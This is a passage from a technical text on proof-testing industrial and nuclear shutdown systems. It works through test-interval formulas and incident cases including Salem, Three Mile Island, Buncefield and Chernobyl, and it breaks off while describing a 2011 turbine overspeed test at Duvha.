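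A fourth channel largely removes the dilemma. With one channel bypassed, a two-out-of-four system operates as two-out-of-three, so a single fault still can't prevent a trip or cause a false one.

The table leaves out common-cause failures, which disable several channels together. If these make up 10% of failures, they add about 0.0004 to the first and third rows, several times the figures already there. Testing one channel at a time helps with these failures only if whoever finds a fault in one channel checks the others for it.

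### Salem, 1983

At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, two circuit breakers in series carried the current that held the control rods above the core. If either opened, the rods would fall and stop the reactor. Each breaker had two devices that could open it: an undervoltage attachment, which acted when it lost power, and a shunt trip, which acted when it received power. NRC's *Failure of Reactor Trip Breakers (Westinghouse DB-50) to Open* (1983) explains that some plants, including Salem, sent automatic signals only to the undervoltage attachment, while a manual trip used both devices.

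On 22 February 1983, Unit 1 was starting up at 20% power when the water in a steam generator fell to the trip limit. The protection system sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. About three seconds later, an operator who had already seen the water level dropping tripped the reactor by hand, and the shunt trips opened the breakers. According to NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later analysis of the two events, the plant's investigation focused on why the operator had tripped the reactor and missed the failure of the automatic trip. Staff then restarted the reactor.

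Three days later, at 12% power, the same thing happened, but this time 25 seconds passed before the manual trip. Dircks (1983), then the NRC's executive director for operations, adds in *Salem Restart Status Report* that the operators took about half an hour to recognise that the protection system had failed. The next day, after questions from the NRC, plant staff checked the computer printout for 22 February and found the earlier failure.

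The manual path had worked so promptly that it hid the failure of the automatic path. Anyone who checked only whether the reactor had stopped would have concluded that the system was healthy. To find the fault, an investigator had to determine which device had opened the breakers, and the evidence was a three-second gap on a printout.

The NRC later put the probability of core damage at 0.0023 for each event, or about one in 430, assuming that operators would fail to trip the reactor by hand one time in ten. In the same model, the second breaker added little protection. One breaker had a 0.0015 chance of failing, but if it failed, the other had a 0.19 chance of failing too, so the chance of both failing was 0.00028. With fully independent breakers, it would have been about two in a million.

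Technicians at Salem had tested the part that failed. They tripped each breaker through its undervoltage attachment every two months, as Dircks describes, and exercised the shunt trips every week. A test in August 1982 found a breaker on Unit 2 that wouldn't open, and in January 1983 another Unit 2 breaker stuck during a real trip while its partner opened. Maintenance staff then cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the attachments on Unit 1. Both Unit 1 breakers worked in real trips on 20 February but failed two days later.

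The saw-tooth formula doesn't describe such a fault well, because it assumes that a component works until it fails and then stays failed until somebody repairs it. The latches at Salem seem to have sometimes stuck and sometimes moved freely. Technicians couldn't reproduce the fault after they had lubricated the failed devices. Dircks concluded that the periodic tests had been ineffective at detecting such failures.

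The tests may have contributed to the failure. The NRC staff considered wear from frequent use the most probable cause, sped up by a lack of maintenance and lubrication. Another possible contributor they listed was vibration from repeated operation of the breaker, which could nick the latch surfaces. Opening the breaker every week through the shunt trip would have shaken the undervoltage attachment without testing it. The staff rejected the plant's proposal to continue weekly shunt tests and accepted monthly ones.

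### Testing diverse trip devices separately

The NRC already knew that one trip device could hide the failure of the other during a test. At St. Lucie in Florida in November 1980, staff tracing an electrical fault cut the control power to four trip breakers. All four should have opened at once, but they stuck. NRC's *Inadequate Periodic Test Procedure of PWR Protection System* (1981) explains why routine tests hadn't found the problem. The test signal operated the undervoltage and shunt coils together, so a breaker with a jammed undervoltage device passed as long as its shunt trip worked. Nineteen months before Salem, the NRC recommended that plants test each device separately, but it didn't require a written response.

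After Salem, the NRC required separate tests of the two trip devices, which soon revealed faults. At San Onofre in California, breakers had passed every test through the shunt trip, but four on two units failed to open when technicians used the undervoltage device alone. NRC's *Failure of the Undervoltage Trip Function of Reactor Trip Breakers* (1983) notes that the reactors would still have tripped because the automatic signal there went to both devices. The failures reduced San Onofre's redundancy but did not disable its automatic trip, which is what had happened at Salem. At Maine Yankee, three of eight breakers opened too slowly. One took 10.3 seconds, a delay that a test recording only whether the breaker opened would have missed.

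In July 1983 the NRC sent every reactor operator Generic Letter 83-28, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*. (ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", a foreseeable upset in which the reactor fails to trip.) The letter required plants with trip breakers of this kind to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well, and it required all plants to test the trip system while the reactor was running. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, a 1989 review of the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, confirms that this included independent tests of the different devices that can each cause a trip.

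The two changes belong together. Before the first change, an automatic test signal at Salem reached only the undervoltage attachment, so it tested that device alone. Once the signal drove both devices, the same test would pass if either one worked, the same weakness as at St. Lucie.

As a rough example, suppose two trip devices each have λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, either can open the breaker, and common causes are ignored. With separate yearly tests, the pair has a PFDavg of (λT)²/3, or about 0.00003. With combined yearly tests, one dead device stays hidden for as long as the other works. After ten years there is about a 15% chance that exactly one is dead, and the PFDavg over the eleventh year is about 0.0007, which is 27 times as high as with separate tests, even though every recorded test may have passed.

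The NRC therefore wanted the requirement in the technical specifications, the operating rules attached to each plant's licence. For Westinghouse plants, the specifications were to explicitly require independent tests of the undervoltage and shunt trips while the reactor was producing power.

Technicians can open a trip breaker on a running reactor without dropping the rods, because they first close a bypass breaker that carries the current around it. The other trip breaker stays in service and can still stop the reactor. The bypass breaker becomes part of the shutdown path during the test, so it needs tests of its own. Salem agreed to check the undervoltage devices on its bypass breakers every six months.

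To measure how close a breaker was to failing, the NRC's staff also asked Salem for timed trips every month and force measurements after each maintenance job. The manufacturer rejected any breaker that needed more than 31 ounces of force to open. When the NRC's consultant measured six of Salem's breakers, five needed between 28 and 30 ounces and one needed 38. Dircks reports that the staff wanted to know at once if a breaker exceeded the limit, or if an undervoltage attachment delivered less than twice the force its breaker needed. Such measurements could have given warning at Salem, where worn latches had been losing force while the breakers still passed most of their tests.

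### Bypasses

Voting and bypass breakers let a plant test one part of a shutdown system while another still provides protection. A function with a single sensor or a single output has no spare, so the technician has to disable the function during the test. This is called a bypass, an override or an inhibit. Plants also use bypasses for repairs and start-ups. The operators at Chernobyl disabled several protections before the test that destroyed the reactor in 1986.

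IEC 61511 allows a plant to keep running with a bypass only if a hazard analysis shows that other measures reduce the risk enough in the meantime. The plant must set a time limit in advance, authorise the bypass, record it in a log, and alert operators to it through an alarm or a procedure. HSE inspects against IEC 61511, so it expects much the same of British sites. US nuclear regulations incorporate IEEE 279, which requires a continuous indication in the control room of any protection that staff have deliberately bypassed.

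Someone other than the technician requesting the bypass should authorise it, and that person should know what else is out of service that day. At Turkey Point, for example, transformer maintenance made an ordinary spurious trip much worse.

The time limit matters because a bypassed function with no spare offers no protection. A two-hour bypass once a year adds 2/8,760, or about 0.0002, to the function's probability of failure on demand. Each extra test adds more, which affects the best test interval. A two-week bypass adds about 0.04, which is enough on its own to put the function in SIL 1.

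The substitute protection is often a person with a gauge and a stop button, and the plant has to check that this person could act in time. The NRC's staff checked this at Salem when they reviewed the manual trip as a backup to the breakers. They calculated that after a complete loss of feedwater, operators would have about a minute and a half to trip the turbine, even if the reactor kept running. In a walkthrough of the control room, they found that an operator could complete all the steps there in less than half a minute. Dircks notes that practice also mattered. During the first event, the operator had mistakenly pulled the handle off the trip switch and had to put it back before turning it.

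After the test, the technician has to remove the override, reopen the isolation valve and check that the sensor is reading the real process pressure again. It is easy to skip one of these steps, and nothing happens at the time if somebody does. Suppose that a fraction h of tests leaves the function disabled and nobody notices until the next test. The average probability of failure on demand becomes approximately

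PFDavg ≈ λT/2 + h

With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test, the first term, for hardware failures, is 0.0044. If one test in a hundred leaves the function disabled, the second term adds 0.01. The total is then 0.0144, which lowers the function from SIL 2 to SIL 1, and hardware accounts for less than a third of it. Testing more often would reduce the first term but not the second.

This is why a second person independently confirms that the function is back in service. If the checker catches nine out of ten mistakes, h falls to 0.001 and the total to 0.0054, which is SIL 2 again. The calculation assumes that the checker knows what a working system looks like and inspects this one, rather than signing the form because the first technician is reliable.

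### Three Mile Island, 1979

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the emergency feedwater system was designed to supply water to the steam generators if the main pumps stopped. Each of its two lines had a valve that was supposed to stay open except during a particular test of the emergency pumps. Staff closed both valves for that test on 26 March 1979.

The main feedwater pumps stopped early on 28 March. The emergency pumps started automatically, but both valves were shut, so no water reached the steam generators. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, an operator saw that the pumps were running but missed the two lights showing that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights. Eight minutes into the accident, somebody found the valves shut and opened them from the control room.

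The commission couldn't establish why they were shut. The staff may never have reopened them after the test, or somebody may have closed them by mistake afterwards, either from elsewhere in the plant or in the first moments of the accident. The commission did find that the plant hadn't adequately checked that staff carried out such tests correctly.

The core melted because a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours, while operators who misunderstood the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The closed valves, which are sometimes blamed for the accident, cut off emergency feedwater for eight minutes. The commission concluded that this loss had no significant effect on the outcome, though it added to the operators' confusion.

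A fairly simple change would have been to have the signal that started the emergency pumps also open the valves. Water would then have flowed even if the last test had left them closed. Testing one line at a time would also have helped, because the other line would still have worked if someone forgot to reopen a valve.

### Buncefield, 2005

The Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, is a much clearer case of a test that left the protection disabled. HSE and the Environment Agency published the Competent Authority's official account, *Buncefield*, in 2011 after the criminal trials ended.

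Tank 912 could hold six million litres of petrol. A gauge sent the petrol level to the control room and set off alarms as the tank filled. An independent high-level switch, set above the alarm levels, was supposed to sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. Raising the switch's test lever simulated a full tank and activated the alarm circuit. The lever had to be returned to horizontal for normal service, and a padlock was supposed to hold it there.

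The lever could also drop below the horizontal. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had included this position for customers who wanted to detect a low level instead of a high one. The position had no use on Tank 912, and it disabled the switch.

TAV didn't explain what the padlock was for. Staff at Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch in July 2004, apparently thought it was there to prevent tampering and left it off. After the periodic tests, the lever was either in the disabled position or free to fall into it. Although the technicians had tested the circuit properly and seen it work, they left the tank without its last protection.

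Repeating the test would not have revealed the mistake. Raising the lever again would have activated the alarm again, and letting go would have left the lever as loose as before. An independent checker from the same company would probably have missed it too, since nobody there seems to have known what the padlock did.

On the night of 10 December 2005 the tank was filling from a pipeline that the depot's supervisors didn't control. At 3:05 the next morning the gauge stuck at a reading below all of its alarm levels, so none of the alarms sounded. The switch didn't respond either. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 5:37, and by the time the vapour exploded, just after 6:00, more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people and started a fire that lasted five days. Nobody died, probably in part because it was early on a Sunday.

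The Competent Authority treats the failures of the gauge and the switch together as the immediate cause. Either one would probably have prevented the overflow if it had worked, so the test lever contributed far more here than the closed valves did at Three Mile Island. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week, and each time the depot depended on the switch without knowing that it might be disabled.

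The depot had also been running with protection out of service and no apparent time limit. Staff knew by the first week of April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 didn't work, but they kept using the tank until a new one arrived in July. A neighbouring petrol tank ran without a working switch for at least nine months. The control room's screen displayed a red emergency stop button that was meant to close all the tank valves, but it had never been connected. Several supervisors didn't know this, and the contractor had never tested the button.

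After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal, so a technician who forgets the padlock can no longer disable the switch by letting go of the lever.

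## How often to test

The formula λT/2 always favours more frequent tests because it leaves out the harm that tests do. When that harm is included, there is a best interval, and testing more often than that makes the plant less safe.

### The best interval for a single component

Suppose that each test disables the function for τ hours. With one test every T hours, this adds τ/T to the fraction of time without protection. Suppose also that each test has a probability γ of leaving the function disabled until the next one. (This is the fraction h from the discussion of bypasses.) The unavailability, meaning the average fraction of time in which the function can't act, is then approximately

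U ≈ λT/2 + τ/T + γ

A longer interval increases λT/2 and reduces τ/T. Their sum is smallest where its slope, λ/2 − τ/T², is zero, which gives

T* = √(2τ/λ)

Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely (1981), in *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing*, derived this result for the NRC and tabulated it for the failure rates and test durations that nuclear plants normally encounter. For the running example, with λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a two-hour test, T* is 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks. Leaving γ aside for the moment, other intervals compare as follows:

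| Test interval | Hidden failures (λT/2) | Test downtime (τ/T) | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One week | 0.0001 | 0.0119 | 0.0120 |
| One month | 0.0004 | 0.0027 | 0.0031 |
| 2,000 hours | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 |
| One year | 0.0044 | 0.0002 | 0.0046 |
| Five years | 0.0219 | 0.00005 | 0.0219 |

Weekly tests would put the function in SIL 1, and it would be better off with a single test a year.

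The exact interval matters little near the optimum. In the example, any interval from 1,283 to 3,117 hours keeps the sum within 10% of its minimum. This tolerance is useful because nobody knows λ precisely. Lofgren and colleagues work through a case with a four-hour test and a best estimate of λ = 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, for which T* is 1,633 hours. If the true rate could be anywhere from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, T* could be anywhere from 894 to 2,828 hours. Because T* varies with the inverse square root of λ, a tenfold uncertainty in the failure rate produces only about a threefold uncertainty in the interval. Even at the highest rate, testing every 1,633 hours would keep unavailability less than 20% above its minimum.

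The formula applies to tests on a running plant. When fully closing the shutdown valve stops the process, the valve has nothing to protect during the test, so τ is close to zero. Lost production and the restart limit how often the full test can be done.

A plant can also reduce τ by making the test easy to interrupt. If an operator can cancel the test and restore the function in an emergency, Lofgren and colleagues replace τ with pτ, where p is the chance that the attempt fails. With p = 0.1, the two-hour test counts as twelve minutes, T* falls to about 630 hours, and the minimum sum falls to 0.0006.

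This affects the choice of method for a partial-stroke test. In the earlier example, monthly partial tests with 60% coverage gave the valve a PFDavg of 0.0090. If the technician fits a mechanical block that prevents closure for an hour each month, the downtime adds 1/730, or 0.0014. This raises the total to 0.0103 and puts the valve back in SIL 1. A timed pulse avoids nearly all of this increase because the valve can still close if a demand arrives.

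### Mistakes that a test leaves behind

The term γ doesn't contain T, so no test schedule can reduce it. In the example, if one test in a thousand leaves the function disabled, the lowest possible unavailability is 0.003 instead of 0.002. If one in a hundred does, the minimum is 0.012, and no test interval will bring the function into SIL 2. Lofgren and colleagues point out that T* stays the same as long as the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on the interval.

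Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list several ways a test can leave equipment unavailable. The test can break something at once or introduce a defect that causes a failure later. Technicians can also disconnect or reconnect the component wrongly, or work on the wrong component.

A plant can lower the floor by finding such mistakes before the next test. Suppose one test in a hundred leaves the function disabled, but an operator checks the position of every lever and isolation valve daily. A mistake that the operator can see then lasts at most 24 hours instead of 2,000. Its contribution falls from 0.01 to about 0.0001, a far bigger improvement than changing the test interval could bring. But the daily check won't reveal a defect inside the equipment, or a lever in a position that the operator doesn't know is wrong, as at Buncefield.

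### Two components, tested together or in turn

Suppose that two valves are in series and either can stop the flow. If technicians test both on the same day, the chance that both have failed by a time t later is (λt)², ignoring common causes. Its average over the interval is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (λt)² dt = (λT)²/3

Technicians could instead test the valves half an interval apart, which engineers call staggered testing. For the first half-interval after the test of valve A, the chance that A has failed is λt, while valve B, last tested T/2 earlier, has a chance of λ(t + T/2). The average chance that both have failed is

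(2/T) ∫₀^(T/2) λt × λ(t + T/2) dt = 5(λT)²/24

The other half-interval is the same with the valves swapped. Staggering therefore lowers the average by 37.5% without adding tests, because the two valves are never due for a test at the same time. It also halves the peak chance of a double failure, from (λT)² to (λT)²/2.

The bigger gain comes from common-cause failures. If one cause disables both valves, tests on the same day leave the fault hidden for an average of T/2. With staggered tests, somebody tests one valve or the other every half-interval, so the average is T/4. For two example valves with yearly tests, and with 10% of failures due to common causes, the results are:

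| Schedule | Independent failures | Common-cause failures | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both on the same day | 0.00002 | 0.00044 | 0.00046 |
| Half an interval apart | 0.00001 | 0.00022 | 0.00023 |

Nearly all of the improvement is in the common-cause column. Repairing the valve that failed its test restores the function, but the plant then depends on that valve alone until somebody checks the other. If the cause, such as the wrong lubricant, is still present, the repaired valve may soon fail as well.

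Staggering the tests also makes it less likely that one mistake disables both valves. A crew that tests two valves in one afternoon can forget to reopen both. With staggered tests, two crews would have to make the same mistake months apart. If each crew has a one in a hundred chance of forgetting, independently of the other, the chance that both valves are disabled is one in ten thousand. A misunderstanding shared by every crew would still disable both.

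Test downtime hardly matters for a redundant pair of valves as long as technicians work on one valve at a time, because the other can still act. The unavailability formula alone would therefore allow a plant to test redundant equipment very often. In practice, the trips and wear that tests cause limit how often it can test.

### Trips and wear at US reactors

In 1986, a year without refuelling, the Limerick nuclear plant in Pennsylvania carried out 14,888 tests and other required checks, more than 40 a day. Stello (1988), in *Staff Actions to Reduce Testing at Power*, gave this figure to the NRC's commissioners, who had asked whether plants should test so much equipment while running. The NRC's staff were reviewing the required tests line by line to find those that could disrupt the plant's operation, wore out equipment, exposed workers to radiation or took up more of workers' time than the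 safety benefit justified.

The tests that most often tripped reactors were those of protection-system instruments, turbine valves, control rods, main steam isolation valves and trip breakers. Testing caused the most wear in emergency diesel generators and in pumps tested through undersized return lines. Stello reported that tests of the instruments that trip the reactor or start its emergency systems caused most of the upsets due to testing. But such tests tripped the average plant less than once a year.

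To decide whether even a rare trip is too high a price, one has to compare it with the hidden failures that the test finds. The unavailability formula can't do this, because a trip doesn't disable the shutdown system. It puts the plant through an upset in which other equipment has to work. Kim, Martorell and colleagues (1992), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks*, a study for the NRC also known as NUREG/CR-5775, therefore converted both into a frequency of core damage:

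- Hidden failures contribute λT/2 multiplied by the rise in core damage frequency while the component is out of order.
- Trips contribute the chance that a test causes a trip, multiplied by the chance that the trip leads to core damage, divided by T.

Kim and colleagues call a test worthwhile if the risk from the failures it finds is greater than the risk it causes. The first risk grows with the test interval T while the second shrinks, so testing more often than the break-even interval does more harm than good. The two risks are equal at T*, so the break-even interval is also the one with the lowest total risk.

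They applied the method to main steam isolation valves, which close to stop radioactive coolant from escaping the reactor's containment. In the 1985 records of 30 boiling water reactors, they found 197 events that caused or required a trip. Tests of the isolation valves caused three of these events, and tests of the turbine's overspeed protection caused six. At Dresden 3 in Illinois, for example, a grease-fouled solenoid valve stuck open during a turbine test and tripped the reactor.

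The break-even interval for the isolation valves was 54 days. The standard interval was 91 days, so the test was worthwhile, but Quad Cities in Illinois had been testing its valves every two weeks. Kim and colleagues thought that plants could extend the interval to 150 days with only a marginal increase in risk. In their figures, the total risk rises from 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.6 × 10⁻⁷ per year, a 38% increase in a very small risk.

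The 54-day break-even interval depends on just three trips, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and on how they are counted. They estimated a 6.7% chance that a test causes a trip by applying the share of comparable events that tests had caused, three out of nine, to a frequency of 0.8 events a year from a risk study of the Peach Bottom plant. Dividing the three trips by the roughly 120 quarterly tests at the 30 reactors gives only 2.5%. That would lower the break-even interval to about 33 days, so testing every two weeks would still be too often.

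Kim and colleagues modelled the wear that testing causes in a diesel generator. When new, the generator has a 2% chance of failing on demand and develops hidden faults at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. They estimated that each test raises the chance of failing on demand by 0.39% of its original value and the rate of hidden faults by 0.55%. Eventually, the accumulated wear increases the risk of failure by more than the next test reduces it. This happens after 61 monthly tests, about five years after an overhaul, or after 111 quarterly tests, about 28 years after one.

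Quarterly tests can remain worthwhile for longer simply because more faults build up between them, so this result doesn't necessarily favour quarterly testing. When each schedule reaches its limit, the total risk from hidden faults and wear is about three times as high with quarterly tests as with monthly ones. By the model's formulas, five years after an overhaul, hidden faults and wear together make the generator unavailable about 1.4% of the time with monthly tests and 2.6% with quarterly tests, in addition to the original 2%. With these parameters, a timely overhaul seems a better way to deal with wear than less frequent testing.

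### Relaxing the intervals

The NRC published its staff's full review in December 1992 as NUREG-1366. NRC's *Line-Item Technical Specifications Improvements to Reduce Surveillance Requirements* (1993), a letter to all reactor operators, summarised the outcome. Less testing at power could improve safety and reduce wear, but most of the tests were important, and only a small fraction of the intervals warranted relaxation. Plants could choose whether to adopt the changes. The draft guidance that Marcus (1993), in *Associated Documents for Proposed Generic Letter on Reduced Testing Requirements*, released for comment included the following:

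| Test | Previous interval | Recommended interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control rod movement, pressurised water reactors | 31 days | 92 days |
| Turbine valves | 7 days | 92 days, if the manufacturer agrees |
| Auxiliary feedwater pumps | One month | Three months, staggered |
| Nozzles that spray water inside the containment | 5 years | 10 years |

For some relays that start emergency equipment, the guidance recommended staggering the tests and moved the riskiest tests to refuelling outages. It also changed what happens after friction jams a control rod in a boiling water reactor. Operators had been required to test the other rods at least once every 24 hours, and the guidance reduced this to one test within 24 hours and weekly tests after that. The prompt first test is still a sensible precaution because whatever jammed one rod could also jam others.

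The change for turbine valves was the largest. Six trips in 30 reactor-years is one every five years per reactor. If there were a thirteenth as many tests, and each was no more likely to cause a trip than before, there would be one trip every 65 years. Kim and colleagues doubted that the risk per test would stay the same after large extensions, because staff who rarely do a test make more mistakes. They advised against using their analysis to justify making an interval much more than double its original length.

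Longer intervals also reduce protection. When the owners of Westinghouse reactors asked in 1983 to test their trip systems less often, the NRC expected fewer inadvertent trips but slightly lower availability of the trip system, according to its *Issue 112*. The NRC accepted the proposal with limitations.

Stello had suggested going further by setting reliability goals and letting plants lengthen their test intervals if their own failure records showed that they met the goals. US plants can now do something similar. Under a surveillance frequency control programme, a plant moves many of its test intervals out of the technical specifications and changes them itself by an approved method. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, sets out the method in guidance it revised in April 2007, which the NRC makes public.

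Engineers put the proposed interval into the plant's risk model and calculate how it would change the frequencies of core damage and of a large early release of radioactivity. They do this for the single change and for all such changes together, since small relaxations can add up. They also consider what the model may miss, such as failure mechanisms that take longer than the old interval to develop. A panel at the plant makes the decision, and later reassesses the interval and adjusts it if necessary.

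The same approach can justify more frequent tests of important equipment. In the formula of Kim and colleagues, the break-even interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the risk that a component's failure would add. If one component's failure would add a hundredth as much risk as another's, its break-even interval is ten times as long, other things being equal. *Risk-Informed Optimization of Surveillance Test Intervals* (Sirén and Jänkälä, 2016) describes a review at the Loviisa plant in Finland that aimed to balance the testing schedule in this way.

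### Overdue and deferred tests

The calculated PFDavg holds only if technicians test at least as often as the calculation assumes. US nuclear rules generally allow an overrun of 25%, so a test due every 24 months can be done up to 30 months after the last one. The allowance makes scheduling easier, but a plant that always used it would have a PFDavg 25% higher than it calculated.

A single long deferral adds more risk than you can see from the average over the whole interval. Suppose the example valve is due for its yearly test and the plant postpones it by six months to avoid a shutdown. PFDavg over the whole eighteen months is 0.0066, which is in SIL 2. But the probability that the valve has failed rises from 0.0088 when the test is due to 0.0131 when it takes place. The average during the six extra months is 0.011, which is in SIL 1. That is the relevant figure for approving the deferral,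 because the decision affects only those six months.

A deferral resembles a bypass and deserves similar controls, including approval from somebody who isn't responsible for production. Without a firm new date, the plant may postpone the test again for the same reason.

### Revising the failure rate

Plants usually start with a failure rate from a handbook or manufacturer and should correct it as their own results come in. A standard way to do this is to treat the assumed rate as earlier experience. For instance, a plant could count a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour as one failure in a million hours, then add its own failures and operating hours.

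Suppose a plant tests 20 valves every year for five years, a total of 876,000 valve-hours. At the assumed failure rate, that comes to about 0.9 expected failures.

- If it finds none, the revised rate is 1/1,876,000, or about 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and T* for a two-hour test rises from 2,000 to about 2,740 hours.
- If it finds three, the revised rate is 4/1,876,000, or about 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and T* falls to about 1,370 hours.

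Engineers judge how many hours of imaginary experience to give the handbook figure. They should give it fewer if the plant's conditions differ greatly from those in which the handbook's data were collected.

Ten yearly tests without a failure are weak evidence that a single valve is reliable. A valve with a failure rate of λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour has a 92% chance of passing all ten, but a valve that fails ten times as often still has a 42% chance. Test records can also miss failures if technicians clean and lubricate the valve just before testing it, because the test then shows only that the valve works when freshly lubricated. The plant may then lengthen the test interval because its records show too few failures.

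A good record is more convincing when there is also a physical reason for it. The McGuire plant in North Carolina wanted to test the doors of its ice condenser, a store of ice that absorbs steam in an accident, without a special shutdown. The doors had passed every test for six years. According to Marcus's documents, their design also kept condensation from freezing, a common cause of stuck doors.

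All of these calculations assume that faults appear at a steady rate. But a repair or modification can disable a function suddenly, so plants test after changes as well as on schedule. The same reasoning applies to halt mechanisms for AI systems that change often. Other faults develop too slowly for a short run of good results to rule them out. At San Onofre in California, air-flow tests of the containment spray nozzles gave acceptable results in 1980, 1983 and 1988. A test in 1991 led the plant to find seven nozzles clogged with a coating that workers had applied to the carbon steel pipes in 1977. On a ten-year schedule, the next test after 1988 would have been in 1998. The NRC kept its ten-year recommendation for plants with stainless steel pipes, but required those with carbon steel pipes to justify any extension.

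## Full tests and the accidents they have caused

A shutdown function can pass all its partial tests and still fail in an emergency, because some faults appear only when all the parts act together under real pressure, flow and heat. Most of the leaking seats that Nigri and colleagues reported were faults of this kind.

One reason is that a valve can need more force to close against higher pressure. Suppose its spring delivers 10 kilonewtons, and closing it takes 3 to overcome stem friction plus 8 to overcome the full process pressure. The valve closes easily in an empty pipe. At half pressure it needs 7 kilonewtons (3 plus 4) and still closes, but at full pressure it needs 11 and stalls.

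Full tests can also reveal delays that separate tests miss. A sensor that responds in two seconds, logic that takes one and a valve that takes ten may each pass their own test, but together they take thirteen seconds, which is too slow for a reactor that can tolerate only twelve. Valves can also slow each other down. If ten valves vent air into one exhaust line, each may close quickly when tested alone but slowly when all ten close at once.

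### Using a planned stop

When a plant is about to stop for maintenance, operators can use the shutdown system to stop it. They reduce production until a sudden stop would do little damage, then simulate a dangerous reading at the sensor and let the whole shutdown sequence run. They time how long the valve takes to close, then release the pressure downstream of it and watch whether the pressure rises again, which would mean the valve leaks.

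A test at reduced load is safer but proves less, as the spring example shows. An engineer can partly make up for this by measuring the force the actuator used and calculating the force it would need at full pressure.

The plant should run the test at the start of the stop, before technicians clean and lubricate the valve, and base the valve's failure rate on that result. A second test just before the restart can catch mistakes made during maintenance.

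### Counting a real trip as a test

An unplanned trip has already stopped production, so the plant may as well use it as a test. The example valve with a full test every five years has a PFDavg of 0.022. If a trip halfway through the interval reveals everything a full test would, the figure falls to 0.011. If it reveals only 70% of dangerous undetected failures, the figure falls to 0.014. The plant can claim the lower figure only after the trip, because it can't schedule real trips. If it then postpones the next full test to five years after the trip, the remaining 30% of failures can stay hidden for seven and a half years.

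Before a trip can count, staff need to have recorded:

- which sensors passed their limits, and when
- whether the automatic signal or a person started the shutdown
- which devices acted, each identified separately
- when each valve began to move and when it finished closing
- the pressure and flow at the time
- whether each valve sealed, checked before anyone adjusted it

The plant also has to record which parts of the shutdown system the trip didn't test. A trip on high pressure doesn't test the temperature sensor, and a trip from the manual button may bypass the sensors and logic altogether.

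When two valves are in series, the first to close stops the flow, and the other then closes against much less pressure. A trip therefore tests only one of them under load.

### Chernobyl, 1986

In the test that destroyed Unit 4 at Chernobyl, engineers wanted to know whether a turbine, after they cut off its steam, would generate enough electricity as it slowed down to keep cooling pumps running until the emergency diesel generators took over. They were not testing the shutdown system, which was supposed to make the reactor safe if anything went wrong.

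The first account of the Chernobyl accident by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, in 1986, relied on Soviet experts who blamed the operators almost entirely. The group's revised report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, put more weight on the reactor's design.

The procedure called for running the test at 700 megawatts of thermal power. But the reactor had spent about 11 hours at half power on 25 April, and soon after midnight its power dropped to 30 megawatts. Xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core. The operators withdrew almost all the control rods but could raise the power only to 200 megawatts, and they decided on the spot to run the test at that level.

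The 1986 account listed three protections that staff had disabled. INSAG-7 reached different conclusions about all of them:

| Protection | What staff did | Effect on the accident, according to INSAG-7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency core cooling | Blocked it the previous afternoon, with the chief engineer's approval | None, though blocking it for so long showed a poor attitude to safety |
| Trip when both turbines stop | Blocked it at 00:43, as normal procedures required at low power | The trip might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier |
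| Trip on low water level in the steam drums | Didn't reset it for the change in power | None, because it still worked at the lower level |

In 1986 the group wrote that the turbine trip would have saved the reactor. But that trip would have inserted the same control rods as the emergency button, and inserting them from the positions where the operators had left them was dangerous.

Each rod had a section that absorbed neutrons and, below it, a section of graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than water. When the rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod started down, the absorber entered at the top while the graphite pushed water out of the bottom. Reactivity, the tendency of the chain reaction to grow, fell at the top of the core and rose at the bottom. The two halves of the core were behaving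 almost like separate reactors that night, so absorption at the top did little to restrain the reaction at the bottom.

Full insertion took 18 seconds. At a steady speed, the graphite would have taken about three seconds to move through the water at the bottom.

The test began at 01:23:04. Four of the eight main pumps were powered by the slowing turbine, so water flow fell and more of the water boiled. With this reactor in its condition that night, more steam increased the power. An operator pressed the emergency button at 01:23:40, and the reactor exploded within seconds. The IAEA report says that nobody knows for certain what started the surge, but that inserting the rods was probably decisive. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, the explosion killed two workers and acute radiation syndrome killed another 28 people within weeks.

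Engineers had discovered the rod problem in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised design changes, and the organisation said it would restrict the complete withdrawal of rods, but neither promise was kept. Apparently, many people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. A shutdown test with many rods already partly inserted would probably have encouraged that belief, because the absorbers would have started to reduce reactivity at once.

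### Duvha, 2011

At the Duvha coal-fired power station in South Africa, a turbine's shutdown system failed during a test. The law required Eskom, the state electricity company, to test each turbine's overspeed protection once a year. A turbine connected to the grid can't easily overspeed because the grid holds it to a fixed speed, 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) at Duvha. If the connection breaks while steam is still flowing, the turbine accelerates, and the protection has to shut off the steam before the turbine breaks apart.

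Fin24's *Eskom reports 600MW electricity shortage* (2011) describes a turbine overspeed test. Operators disconnect the unit from the grid and gradually open a steam valve until the turbine exceeds 3,300 rpm, 10% above its normal speed. A bolt mechanism should then shut the turbine down.

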